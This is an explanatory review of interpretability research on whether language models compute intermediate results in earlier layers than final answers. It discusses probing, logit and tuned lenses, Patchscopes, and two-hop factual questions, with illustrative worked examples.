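# Do intermediate results appear in earlier layers than the final answer? Layer order as a test of step-by-step computation inside language models

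## What is the layer-order test, and what does it predict?

Today's language models predict the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the layer below. In the layer-order test, a researcher gives a model a question that takes at least two steps, has it answer without writing any steps down, and searches its internal state, layer by layer, for the result of each step. The test is meant to detect *sequential latent computation*, in which the model computes an early result inside its layers and then uses it to compute the answer, without writing the early result out. The *layer-order prediction* is that, if the model works this way, the early result should become readable at a lower layer than the answer that depends on it.

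A person answering the question "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and loses 5. How many are left?" would multiply 3 by 4 to get 12, then subtract 5 to get 7. The 12 is an *intermediate value*, a result that a later step needs and that the question does not state. The 7 is the *final value*, the answer to the question. Neither number occurs in the question, so a 12 or a 7 inside the model cannot be a copy from the input.

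When allowed to write freely, most current models would write "3 × 4 = 12" before answering. The usual description of such writing, a series of intermediate steps that lead to the final answer, comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022). A *direct answer* comes immediately after the question, with no written steps. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (Yu, 2024) forced direct answers by ending each problem with an instruction to "answer directly with A=xxx" and then the characters "A=", so the model only had to add the number.

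Direct answers interest AI safety researchers because people can read a model's written steps but cannot easily read the rest of its computation. In *measuring no cot math time horizon*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had models solve easy maths problems in a single *forward pass* (one run of the input through all the layers) as a proxy for how well they reason without writing out their steps. Most of the gains since GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, have come from written reasoning rather than more reasoning within one pass, according to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

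### Inside one forward pass

The model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Each token has a *position*, its place in the sequence. In the four models that Merin (2026) examined in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, every digit is its own token, so 7 is one token and 12 is two.

At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that at first represents only the token there. Each layer adds to this vector, and the result after each layer is called a *hidden state*, so a model with 32 layers produces 32 hidden states per token. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and chooses the next token from that distribution.

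A layer has two parts, which run in a fixed order. The *attention* sublayer moves information between positions by adding information from one token's vector to another's, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The *MLP* sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a small, simple neural network) then works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. Both sublayers add to the vector rather than overwrite it, so what one layer adds stays until another layer removes it.

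In Tom's question, the tokens "3" and "4" are at different positions. The simplest way for a model to multiply them is for attention to bring the 3 to a position that already holds the 4, and for an MLP there to compute 12 from the two numbers.

### Why the 12 has to come first

The prediction follows from how the sublayers connect. Write h(l, p) for the hidden state at layer l and position p, and m(l, p) for the vector halfway through layer l, after attention and before the MLP. Leaving out a rescaling that acts on each position separately, the equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* come to this:

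m(l, p) = h(l−1, p) + attention[h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, p)]

h(l, p) = m(l, p) + MLP[m(l, p)]

Substituting the upper line into the lower one shows that h(l, p) depends only on the hidden states of layer l−1 at positions 1 to p. It therefore receives no information from higher layers, later tokens, or other positions in the same layer.

Now suppose that some sublayer in layer l subtracts 5 from 12 at position p. If attention does the subtraction, its only inputs are states of layer l−1, so one of those states, at position p or to its left, must already hold the 12. If the MLP does it, the 12 must be in m(l, p), and it can have got there in three ways:

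- It was already in h(l−1, p), and the model carried it up.
- An earlier position held it at layer l−1, and attention in layer l fetched it.
- Attention in layer l produced it on the spot from the 3 and the 4.

In every case the 12 appears before the 7, always in an earlier sublayer but not always in an earlier layer. In the last case, the attention half of layer l produces the 12 and the MLP half produces the 7, so a researcher who looks only at each layer's output may see both for the first time at layer l.

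The derivation holds within a single forward pass, so the test needs direct answers, with no intermediate steps written out. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe information as moving on a grid of layers and tokens, where it can go only up to a deeper layer or right to a later token. It can return to a lower layer only through a written token. Once the model has written "12", the next forward pass takes that token in at the bottom of the stack, and the subtraction can then happen at a lower layer than the one where the multiplication finished.

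The derivation covers all positions up to p because the model may compute the 12 and the 7 at different tokens. It can compute the 12 as soon as it has read "3 boxes of 4", but it can't compute the 7 before the token "5", because no earlier state can take the loss into account. Suppose the model computes the 12 at "pens" and the 7 at "5", and attention later copies only the 7 to the last position. A researcher who checks only the last position will find a 7 there and no 12 at any layer, although the model did multiply and then subtract. A test at one position therefore tests a narrower claim.

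Other researchers have stated stronger versions of the prediction. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) expected later steps of a composite computation to run in later layers, and problems with more steps to use more layers. They found no evidence for either in their experiments on the Llama 3.1 models. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) stated the prediction for chains of facts, such as the capital of the country in which a given city lies. Each fact in the chain is a *hop*, and the unstated link between two hops (here the country) is a *bridge entity*. If a separate group of layers resolves each hop, each successive entity should first become readable in a later layer, and all the bridge entities should be about equally easy to read. The equations imply only that a value cannot appear before another value from which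 the model computed it, and they don't imply anything about how easy either value is to read.

### Present, readable, used

The reasoning above holds only if the step that yields 7 uses the 12. Later layers don't necessarily build on earlier ones. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) argue that the number of layers measures only the opportunities for sequential computation, and they define when two layers use one. Layer j's computation depends on that of an earlier layer i if what layer j adds to the vector differs depending on whether layer i has run. Otherwise, the two layers compute independently.

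Kim and Lim measured this difference between neighbouring layers in seven open models, relative to the size of the later layer's whole contribution. It averaged 0.30 to 0.43 at the start of training (or in the earliest version available) and 0.52 to 0.80 at the end, so trained layers do depend on one another. But this dependence could be any small adjustment, and the measurement can't distinguish such adjustments from steps like the one from 12 to 7.

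Finding the 12 in an earlier layer than the 7 also doesn't show that the model used the 12 to get the 7. The phrase "3 boxes of 4" might produce a 12 in an early layer by association, while other layers reach the 7 by a separate route. Tom's question happens to allow such a route, because 3 + 4 is also 7. A model that mistakenly added the first two numbers would answer correctly, and it might also hold a 12 that it never used. Testing many versions of the question with different numbers removes coincidences like this, but it doesn't rule out parallel routes in general. If the model computes the 7 from the 12, the 12 must come no later than the 7, but that order is not sufficient evidence that it does.

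The derivation is about values that are *present*, but an experiment can only show that a value is *decodable*, meaning that a stated method can read it from a hidden state above a stated threshold. The method may be a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to predict the value from hidden states), the logit lens (which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state) or Patchscopes (which inserts a hidden state into another prompt to see what the model writes about it). The first layer at which the method succeeds is the *earliest decodable layer*.

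The derivation implies that the 12 is first present in the same layer as the 7 or an earlier one. The experiment, however, measures the earliest layer at which each value can be decoded. If the method never reports a value that is absent, it can't decode a value before the value is present, but the lag can differ between values. Suppose the 12 is present from layer 14 but readable only from layer 22, while the 7 forms at layer 18 and is readable from layer 19. The 7 then becomes readable before the 12, even though the model multiplied and then subtracted. An early guess could also make the answer appear first, even with a perfect method. If the model guesses 7 at layer 5 and properly computes it at layer 20, the 7 counts as readable from layer 5.

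Merin's experiments show how much presence, readability and use can differ. To establish presence, Merin made sets of ten maths questions that differed in a single digit, so any difference between their hidden states at the last token had to come from that digit. A probe that could compare the whole set recovered the digit with an average accuracy of at least 0.79 in each of the four models. An ordinary probe, which is given one question at a time, had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.27, compared with 0.10 for guessing. More training data raised that to 0.52 at best.

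The reverse case, a value that can be read but isn't used, came from a question asking for the capital of the country a city is in. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary probe could read the country at the last token with 0.92 to 1.00 accuracy from layer 12 upwards. Merin then replaced the entire hidden state at that token with one from a different question (activation patching), and the answer did not change. At an earlier token, swapping only the part of the state that encodes the country did redirect the answer, so the model used the country there and didn't use the copy at the last token.

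### Four possible results

A test on Tom's question can come out in four ways, shown here with imaginary layer numbers.

| Result | What the researcher finds | What it seems to mean at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate first | 12 readable from layer 14, 7 from layer 20 | The model multiplied, then subtracted |
| Both together | 12 and 7 both readable from layer 20 | One combined operation, or two steps too close to separate |
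| Final first | 7 readable from layer 14, 12 from layer 20 | The model did not get the 7 from the 12 |
| Intermediate never | 7 readable from layer 20, 12 at no layer | The model recalled or guessed the answer |

The "both together" result is the least informative, partly because coarse measurement can produce it. To save compute, Yu averaged the hidden states of an 80-layer model over each pair of consecutive layers, and at that resolution two values that emerge one layer apart can appear to emerge together.

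Yu's study, on models that are now old, found two of the other results for the same chains of additions and subtractions. In a small Mistral model trained to drop its written steps gradually, each value became readable just after the one before it, which is the "intermediate first" result. The other model was Qwen2.5-72B, an ordinary chat model told to answer directly. The starting number and the final answer were readable in its later layers, but with more than one step in between, the values in the middle hardly ever were. The model still got 65.2% of the five-step problems right. Yu guessed that it relied on experience instead of calculating.

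Merin's copied digit has since weakened that kind of inference, because a probe at the last token can miss a value that is certainly there. This objection is weaker against Yu than it might seem, since Merin's ordinary probe failed on new wordings but did well on prompts that differed only in their numbers, as Yu's prompts did. Yu's probe also read the starting number at the same position where it missed the middle ones. The missing values may still have been at earlier tokens, where Yu did not look.

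Liu and colleagues reported "final first", which they call *layer-order inversion*, in chains of more than two facts. Their models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, are also old. In Llama 3 8B, on four-hop questions, the answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.24 on average, while the first bridge entity was readable at the token that names the subject only from layer 5.61. They take this as evidence against hop-by-hop computation, and it is the only one of the four results that appears to conflict with the derivation. The conflict is real only if their method, Patchscopes, lags equally for both entities and the early answer is the one the model went on to use. The gap is also only about 1.4 layers.

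## How do researchers find the layer at which a value appears?

Liu and colleagues found a small gap between the layers at which the first bridge entity and the answer appear, but its size depends on how they read entities out of hidden states and averaged the readings. Other choices could have closed or reversed the gap. Researchers mostly read hidden states with linear probes, the logit lens or Patchscopes, and each can miss a value that is present or indicate one that the model has not yet computed.

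### Linear probes

To look for the 12 in Tom's question with a linear probe, a researcher writes many versions of the question with different numbers and runs each one through the model. The researcher saves the hidden state at a chosen token after every layer and labels it with the correct product for that version. For each layer, a separate classifier then learns to predict the product from the saved states. The classifier holds a list of weights w(v) and a constant b(v) for every possible value v, and for a hidden state h it chooses

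predicted value = the v for which w(v) · h + b(v) is largest.

The researcher tests each classifier on versions of the question that were not in its training data, and trains a second set of classifiers for the final answer. Plotting accuracy against layer then gives one curve for the intermediate value and one for the final answer.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. Yu's probes chose among the 20 values from 0 to 19, so guessing would succeed about 5% of the time if all the values were equally common. As a stricter control, researchers shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, because any accuracy that remains can't come from the hidden states. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026), which traces how a model represents speech, compares every probe with both a baseline and a shuffled-label control.

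A probe can miss a value that the model stores in a form the probe can't use. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, add three-digit numbers. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so they used four kinds of probe to look for only the first digit of the sum in the hidden state at the equals sign. A probe that predicted the digit as a point on a straight scale had low accuracy in all 26 layers. A classifier with separate weights for each digit, a probe that read the digit as an angle on a circle, and a small neural network all reached about 92% in the last layers. Sun and colleagues think the model arranges the digits around a circle, which a straight scale can't represent. A researcher who had tried only the straight-scale probe would have wrongly concluded that no layer contained the digit.

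A probe can produce a value that the model has not computed, because it is trained to predict the value from any information in the hidden state. If the state holds two numbers separately, a linear probe can only add up the evidence from each, which isn't enough to multiply them in general. But if the model has mixed the numbers into a code for the pair, the probe can learn a separate answer for every pair. Merin found this problem in Qwen2.5-7B. Just before the model wrote the sum or difference of two digits, a probe could read both the sum and the difference, as well as four random functions of the digits with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. The task did not require the random functions, so the probe's success with the sum was not evidence that the model had added.

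Sun and colleagues tested whether their own probes were doing the addition. If so, the probes should have succeeded as soon as both input numbers were readable. Probes at layer 5 read the individual input digits with an accuracy of 0.88 to 1.00, but probes could read the first digit of the sum with high accuracy only in much deeper layers. Sun and colleagues concluded that the probes were probably refining partial, noisy information about the result, rather than adding the inputs or reading a finished answer. However, the test doesn't rule out that probes in later layers did the addition. The model may store the inputs separately at layer 5, where a small probe with 560 training examples can't combine them, and may then mix them into a joint code some layers before it works out the sum.

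A bigger probe doesn't necessarily recover more information. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers trained four probes of increasing size to read a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. The bigger probes memorised more of the training cases, so accuracy on those cases rose from 0.30 to 0.96 with size, but accuracy on new cases stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, close to the 0.176 expected with no signal.

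Researchers also have to decide whether to label each question with the model's answer or the correct one. In Sun and colleagues' data, the model got about half of the additions wrong, and probes could read both the digit it was about to write and the correct digit with more than 90% accuracy. For questions that a model gets wrong, "the layer of the final value" can therefore mean the layer for the model's answer or the layer for the correct one.

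### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. The model's output layer rescales a hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W, the *unembedding*, to give each token in the vocabulary a score. For the state after an earlier layer l, the lens therefore computes

scores at layer l = W × rescaled h(l)

Each layer adds to the state, so the final state is h(l) plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets these later additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explained in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

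The logit lens works only if the earlier state is already in the form the output layer requires. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) found that, across 18 open models, the right answer became the lens's top token in at least 5% of cases only in the last 12% of the layers. Linear probes on the same models peaked at much more varied depths, but never later than the layer where the lens reached that 5% threshold.

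In a layer-order test, this limitation affects the 12 more than the 7. The model has to put the 7 into output form by the last layer because it is the next token, but it never writes the 12, so it doesn't have to put that value into output form. A logit-lens study could therefore find the 7 but miss the 12 in a model that computed both. If the model splits numbers into digits, the lens can at best show a "1" for the 12, as it would for any number from 10 to 19. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless used the lens to order the two parts of composite tasks in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*.

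The lens can also show tokens that have little to do with the model's prediction. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read. At the "5" in Tom's question, such a lens would show a 5, which would count as an early hit in any version whose answer was 5. They also found that the lens gave some tokens systematically more probability than the final layer did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which studied a family of small models, the lens's output settled between 61% and 90% of the way through the layers, and it settled later for rare tokens in every model. If the bridge entity is a rarer word than the answer, the answer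 could appear first for that reason alone.

Belrose and colleagues designed the *tuned lens* to correct the logit lens. It transforms each layer's state before the output step:

tuned lens at layer l = logit lens of (A(l) × h(l) + b(l))

In the tuned lens, the vector b(l) makes up for the average of what the later layers would add, and the matrix A(l) translates the layer's coding into that of the final layer. Both are trained to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the final output better in every model family tested.

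The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own output, which causes a different problem for layer order. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that the lens would not learn more than the model had, as a probe trained on correct answers might. But a model that answers directly never writes the 12, so the training does not reward the lens for predicting it. The lens could therefore turn a state that clearly holds the 12 but not the 7 into a weak prediction of the 7.

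The two lenses can also disagree about early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied both to older models such as Pythia-6.9B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* With the tuned lens, the model's top guess after layer 1 was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for its final predictions. With the logit lens, most early guesses were outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues believe that the logit lens fails in these layers and that the tuned lens shows real guesses, which the model makes before it has processed much context. To check that the tuned lens wasn't biased towards common words, they retrained it with the weight of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still among the most frequent early guesses. When the layer-1 guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens, later layers changed it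 about 80% of the time.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced *Patchscopes* to get more than a single token or a fixed list of values out of a hidden state. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, applied it to questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. Their procedure had four steps:

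1. Run the question through the model and save the hidden state at one token after one layer.
2. Prepare a second prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the second prompt, but at some layer replace the state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish and continue the text. If it now describes John Lennon, the saved state counts as containing him.

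Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a 2023 chat model. Given the state from layer 1 or 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. Given the state from layer 5, it described the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales. It did not describe Diana herself until it was given the state from layer 6.

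The saved state passes through more layers before any text comes out, and those layers can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. A hit therefore shows that the model can get from the state to the entity with further computation, but not that the entity was already in the state. If the state holds only the song, the remaining layers may recall who performed it, and the model may write that "x" is a song by John Lennon. Similarly, a description of John Lennon may mention Yoko Ono. If a researcher counts any mention as a hit, each entity can seem to appear a full hop too early.

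Ghandeharioun and colleagues also showed that the added layers can complete a whole step. They took 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script, for which Vicuna knew both facts separately. Asked normally, the model answered 20% correctly. They then inserted the state from the end of the phrase describing the company into a prompt that began "The current CEO of". With the best choice of layers for each question, the model answered 50% correctly. They presented this as a way to repair failed reasoning, but the same method can also complete a step that a researcher is only trying to read. In some cases the saved state may contribute nothing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that, on some tasks, descriptions of hidden states contained no more than the describing model could get from the original input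 text.

The method also has many chances to succeed. Biran and colleagues inserted each saved state into every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model that makes 96 texts per state, and one match was enough. The original paper's comparison between Patchscopes and linear probes has a similar problem. Patchscopes used no training data and did significantly better on six of twelve tasks. For example, it named a company's chief executive in 48% of cases, against 5% for the probe. However, Patchscopes was scored as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of text from any insertion layer, whereas the probe made only one prediction.

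### Which token to read

All these methods read one token position at a time. Sun and colleagues read the last position, where the model is about to answer. Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the question.

A researcher who reads only the last position can miss the 12 completely, as in the earlier example, or find the two values in the wrong order. If the model computes the 12 in layer 10 and the 7 in layer 14, but a copy of the 7 reaches the last position in layer 16 and a copy of the 12 only in layer 22, the 7 appears there six layers before the 12. Searching every position gives the correct order, with the 12 four layers before the 7. An ordinary probe can lose a value over a short distance. Merin's probe read a copied digit perfectly on the digit's own token but only at chance level three tokens later.

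Reading every position is safer in this respect, but the additional readings produce more accidental matches. Averaging over layers doesn't help, because it removes the layer order being tested. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) averages the logit-lens probability of the correct intermediate value over all layers and plots it by token position, so the plot can show where in the sequence a value appears, but not in which layer.

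### From curves to an order

To compare two accuracy curves, a researcher has to reduce each to a layer, and there are several ways to do it:

- **First layer above a threshold.** The threshold may be a fixed accuracy, such as 0.5, or a share of the curve's own maximum, such as half or 95%.
- **Layer of steepest rise.** This is the layer with the largest gain in accuracy over the layer before it. The "jumping point" in *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) is a statistic of this type.
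- **Crossing point.** This is the layer at which one value's curve overtakes the other's.
- **Mean earliest decodable layer.** The researcher finds the first successful layer separately for each question, then averages over the questions in which the method succeeded.

These rules can give different layers for the same data. The invented accuracies below are for a probe tested at every second layer on many versions of Tom's question, where guessing would score 0.10.

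| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value (12) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Final value (7) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With a fixed accuracy threshold of 0.40, the final value appears at layer 18, before the intermediate value at layer 20. If the threshold is half of each value's maximum accuracy, the intermediate value appears first, reaching its threshold of 0.25 at layer 14, while the final value reaches its threshold of 0.48 at layer 20. Accuracy also rises most steeply at layer 14 for the intermediate value and layer 20 for the final value. At 95% of the maximum, both values appear at layer 22, and with a fixed threshold of 0.60, the intermediate value never appears. The same accuracies can therefore produce all four possible results of a layer-order test,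 depending on the criterion.

Thresholds relative to the maximum make sense if the probe reads one value less well than the other at every layer, but they can make an absent value seem to appear first. A curve that stays at the guessing level of 0.10 has a half-maximum of 0.05, which it passes at the first layer. Subtracting the guessing level before halving removes this error. In the table, it moves the intermediate value to layer 16 and leaves the final value at layer 20.

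Real data can be similarly ambiguous. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), accuracy for the sum of two numbers levelled off around layers 17 to 18, while accuracy for the carried digits, which the sum depends on, became nearly perfect only around layer 19. If we ordered the results by where accuracy levelled off, we would conclude that the model finished the sum before the carries. The paper describes the two as almost simultaneous.

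Some researchers check a layer number by intervening in the model. Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state from a question with the possible answers "positive" and "negative" and inserted it at the same layer into a run of a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. When they inserted it in the lower layers, the model still answered with a letter, and when they inserted it in the higher layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of their four models, the switch happened close to the layer they had found with the tuned lens. In Llama 3 8B it didn't, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, kept appearing among the top guesses. The layers found by reading and by intervention can be much further apart. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing that information affected the model's behaviour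 only from around layer 36. That result comes from one model and 28 base conversations.

### Chance matches

Lucky guesses at a constant rate raise an accuracy curve by about the same amount at every layer, so a threshold set above that level avoids the problem. This doesn't work for the mean earliest decodable layer, because that measure uses the first success in each question, and a lucky success counts as much as a real one.

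Suppose a method reports a value by accident with a probability of 5% at each layer, independently of the other layers. The probability of no false report in ten layers is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. If the value really becomes readable at layer 15, the average first layer on record will be

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^14 ≈ 10.7.

A rarer value that becomes readable at layer 12, with a false-match rate of 0.5%, would have a recorded average of about 11.7. The common value would therefore appear to come first, even though the rare one became readable three layers earlier. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so in practice false matches will tend to occur in consecutive layers, and the shift will be smaller than in this calculation.

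A false-match rate of 5% per layer is plausible for Patchscopes, because it generates 96 texts for each saved state, and one accidental match in every 2,000 texts is enough to reach that rate. Liu and colleagues note that states from low layers can yield more or less random text, which often names countries and cities that may happen to be the bridge entity. They reported results with and without filters for such matches. Small numbers are also prone to accidental matches, since any method is far more likely to produce "7" by chance than "Yoko Ono".

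Common words can also appear in early layers because the model is actually predicting them. Gupta and colleagues found that words like "the" first became the tuned lens's top prediction around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns and verbs.

Requiring a value to be readable in two layers in a row would reduce the 40% chance of a false match to about 2%, if false matches in different layers were independent. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer at which a token entered the top ranks and stayed there, and found much the same pattern as for the layer at which it first entered. Researchers can also measure the false-match rate directly by searching the layers, on each question, for the answer to an unrelated question.

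### Questions without a reading

The mean earliest decodable layer leaves out questions in which the method never found the value, so a value that is rarely readable can seem to appear early if the few successful readings come from early layers. Suppose that, in a set of 100 questions, a method reads the final value in only 10, always at layer 4, and the intermediate value in 80, always at layer 9. The final value's mean is five layers earlier, even though the method found only the intermediate value in at least 70 of the questions.

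Chance matches make this worse. With a 5% false-match rate at each of 32 layers, a value that the model never computes would still match in at least one layer for 81% of questions, and the first match would be at layer 12.3 on average.

Biran and colleagues reported the share of questions in which they found each entity, along with the average layer. In Llama 2 13B, they found the bridge entity at the last token of the first hop in 49% of the questions that the model answered correctly, and the final answer at the end of the question in 71%, so the two averages describe different sets of questions. Liu and colleagues dealt with this in Llama 3 8B by also comparing the two layers within each question, using only questions in which they could read both entities. That left 116 of the 275 four-hop questions that the model had answered correctly, so the comparison doesn't cover the other 159.

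A researcher can keep all the questions by counting a value that never becomes readable as appearing after the last layer, and reporting the median instead of the mean. In the invented example, the median for the intermediate value is layer 9, and the final value has no median layer.

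## In questions that chain two facts, does the linking fact appear before the answer?

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" one hop at a time, a model must work out that the performer is John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then recall that his spouse is Yoko Ono. In the pretrained models that researchers have searched for both entities, Lennon usually becomes readable several layers before Ono, which matches the layer-order prediction. But the two become readable at different tokens, and it is harder to show that the model uses Lennon to find Ono.

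### Evidence for each hop

This research starts with Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They ran the prompts on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model.

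For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. Then they changed the description so that it no longer fitted him, by swapping the song (for "Thriller") or the relation (for "a plagiarist of"). If the model resolves the description, his name should be more probable with the original wording. At the best layer, this was true for 71% of song swaps in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance. For relation swaps, the figures were 63% and 76%.

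The test of the second hop was an intervention. If R(x) is the lens's log probability for the bridge entity given hidden state x, they moved x slightly in the direction that raises R fastest:

new x = x + α × (gradient of R at x)

They then checked whether increasing α from zero made the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts for the three model sizes. So larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

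Both tests succeeded in up to 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance. Yang and colleagues call this moderate evidence of two-hop reasoning. However, two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed in about 45% of prompts, so the combined figure doesn't suggest that the bridge steers the answer more often in the prompts where the model recalls it.

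These experiments didn't compare the layer of the bridge with the layer of the answer. In the smallest model, the first-hop evidence from song swaps was strongest in the last layer, which is too late for any further step. This may be because the logit lens works poorly in early layers rather than because the bridge appears late.

### Where the bridge and the answer appear

Biran and colleagues looked for both entities with Patchscopes in six models from 2023 and 2024. For each model, they started with 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those it could answer from part of the wording. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then sampled 172 to 656 questions that the model answered correctly, and 202 to 595 that it answered wrongly although it knew both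 facts separately.

The table shows the results for the correctly answered questions. Each cell gives the average first layer at which Patchscopes found the entity and, in brackets, the share of questions in which Patchscopes found it at any layer.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
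| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In all six models, the bridge appears at "Imagine" 3.6 to 9.2 layers before the answer appears at the last token. Biran and colleagues concluded that lower layers resolve the first hop and later layers use the result for the second.

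At the last token alone, the answer comes before the bridge in Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models, and after it in the other three. The averages cover different sets of questions. The model also may not need a copy of the bridge at the last token, because attention there can fetch Lennon's spouse directly from the state at "Imagine".

The layer where the answer first appears also depends heavily on the method. Biran and colleagues separately applied the output layer to what each sublayer added at the last token, and recorded when the predicted word first ranked highest. In Llama 2 13B, this happened on average at layer 33.1 for MLPs and 32.0 for attention, about 15 layers later than the answer first appeared under Patchscopes. The bridge still appears before the answer on either measure, but we can't conclude that the model finishes the second hop at layer 17.

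Patchscopes also found the correct answer at the last token in 33% to 65% of the questions that the models got wrong. For Pythia 6.9B, the rate was 65% on questions the model got wrong and 80% on questions it got right. Either the models often had the right answer and then dropped it, or Patchscopes completed the second hop in its own extra layers.

### What differs when the model gets it wrong

Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they resolve the first hop too late. The layer where the bridge appears supports this in only some models. At "Imagine", the bridge appeared 3.0 layers later when Llama 3 8B answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The delay was 2.1 layers in Llama 3 70B, 1.3 in Pythia 12B and only 0.2 in Llama 2 7B. In the other two models, the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

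They also studied when information moves from "Imagine" to the last token. In *attention knockout*, they stopped the last token from attending to "Imagine" during a window of seven layers and checked whether the output changed. They combined this with two ways of reading the bridge at the last token, and at least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. We can't tell from this combined figure how often knockout alone changed the answer. When it did, the model needed something from "Imagine", but that could have been the song rather than its performer.

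Llama 3 8B fits the "too late" explanation well. In its correct answers, the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the transfer at 10.2. In its wrong answers, the transfer came first, at 7.5, and the bridge at 11.9, as though the last token had received its information before Lennon appeared. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B show the same reversal, but the other three models don't. The reversal may also be partly an artefact of the knockout test, which was looser for wrong answers. For a correct answer, the knockout had to make the model lose that answer, while for a wrong answer any change in the text counted, and an easier criterion tends to be met at an earlier layer.

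### Back-patching

If the second hop fails because the bridge arrives after the layers that know about spouses, then giving the model another pass through those layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with *back-patching*:

1. Run the question and save the hidden state at one token after a later layer, for example layer 20.
2. Run the same question again, but at an earlier layer, for example layer 8, replace the state at that token with the saved one.
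3. Let the model continue from there to its answer.

The researchers tried back-patching at "Imagine" and at the last token, with every combination of a later source layer and an earlier target layer. They counted a question as repaired if any combination gave the correct answer. The share of wrongly answered questions that were repaired ranged from 32% (Llama 2 13B, at "Imagine") to 66% (Pythia 6.9B, also at "Imagine"). In the four Llama models, back-patching worked slightly more often at the last token than at "Imagine".

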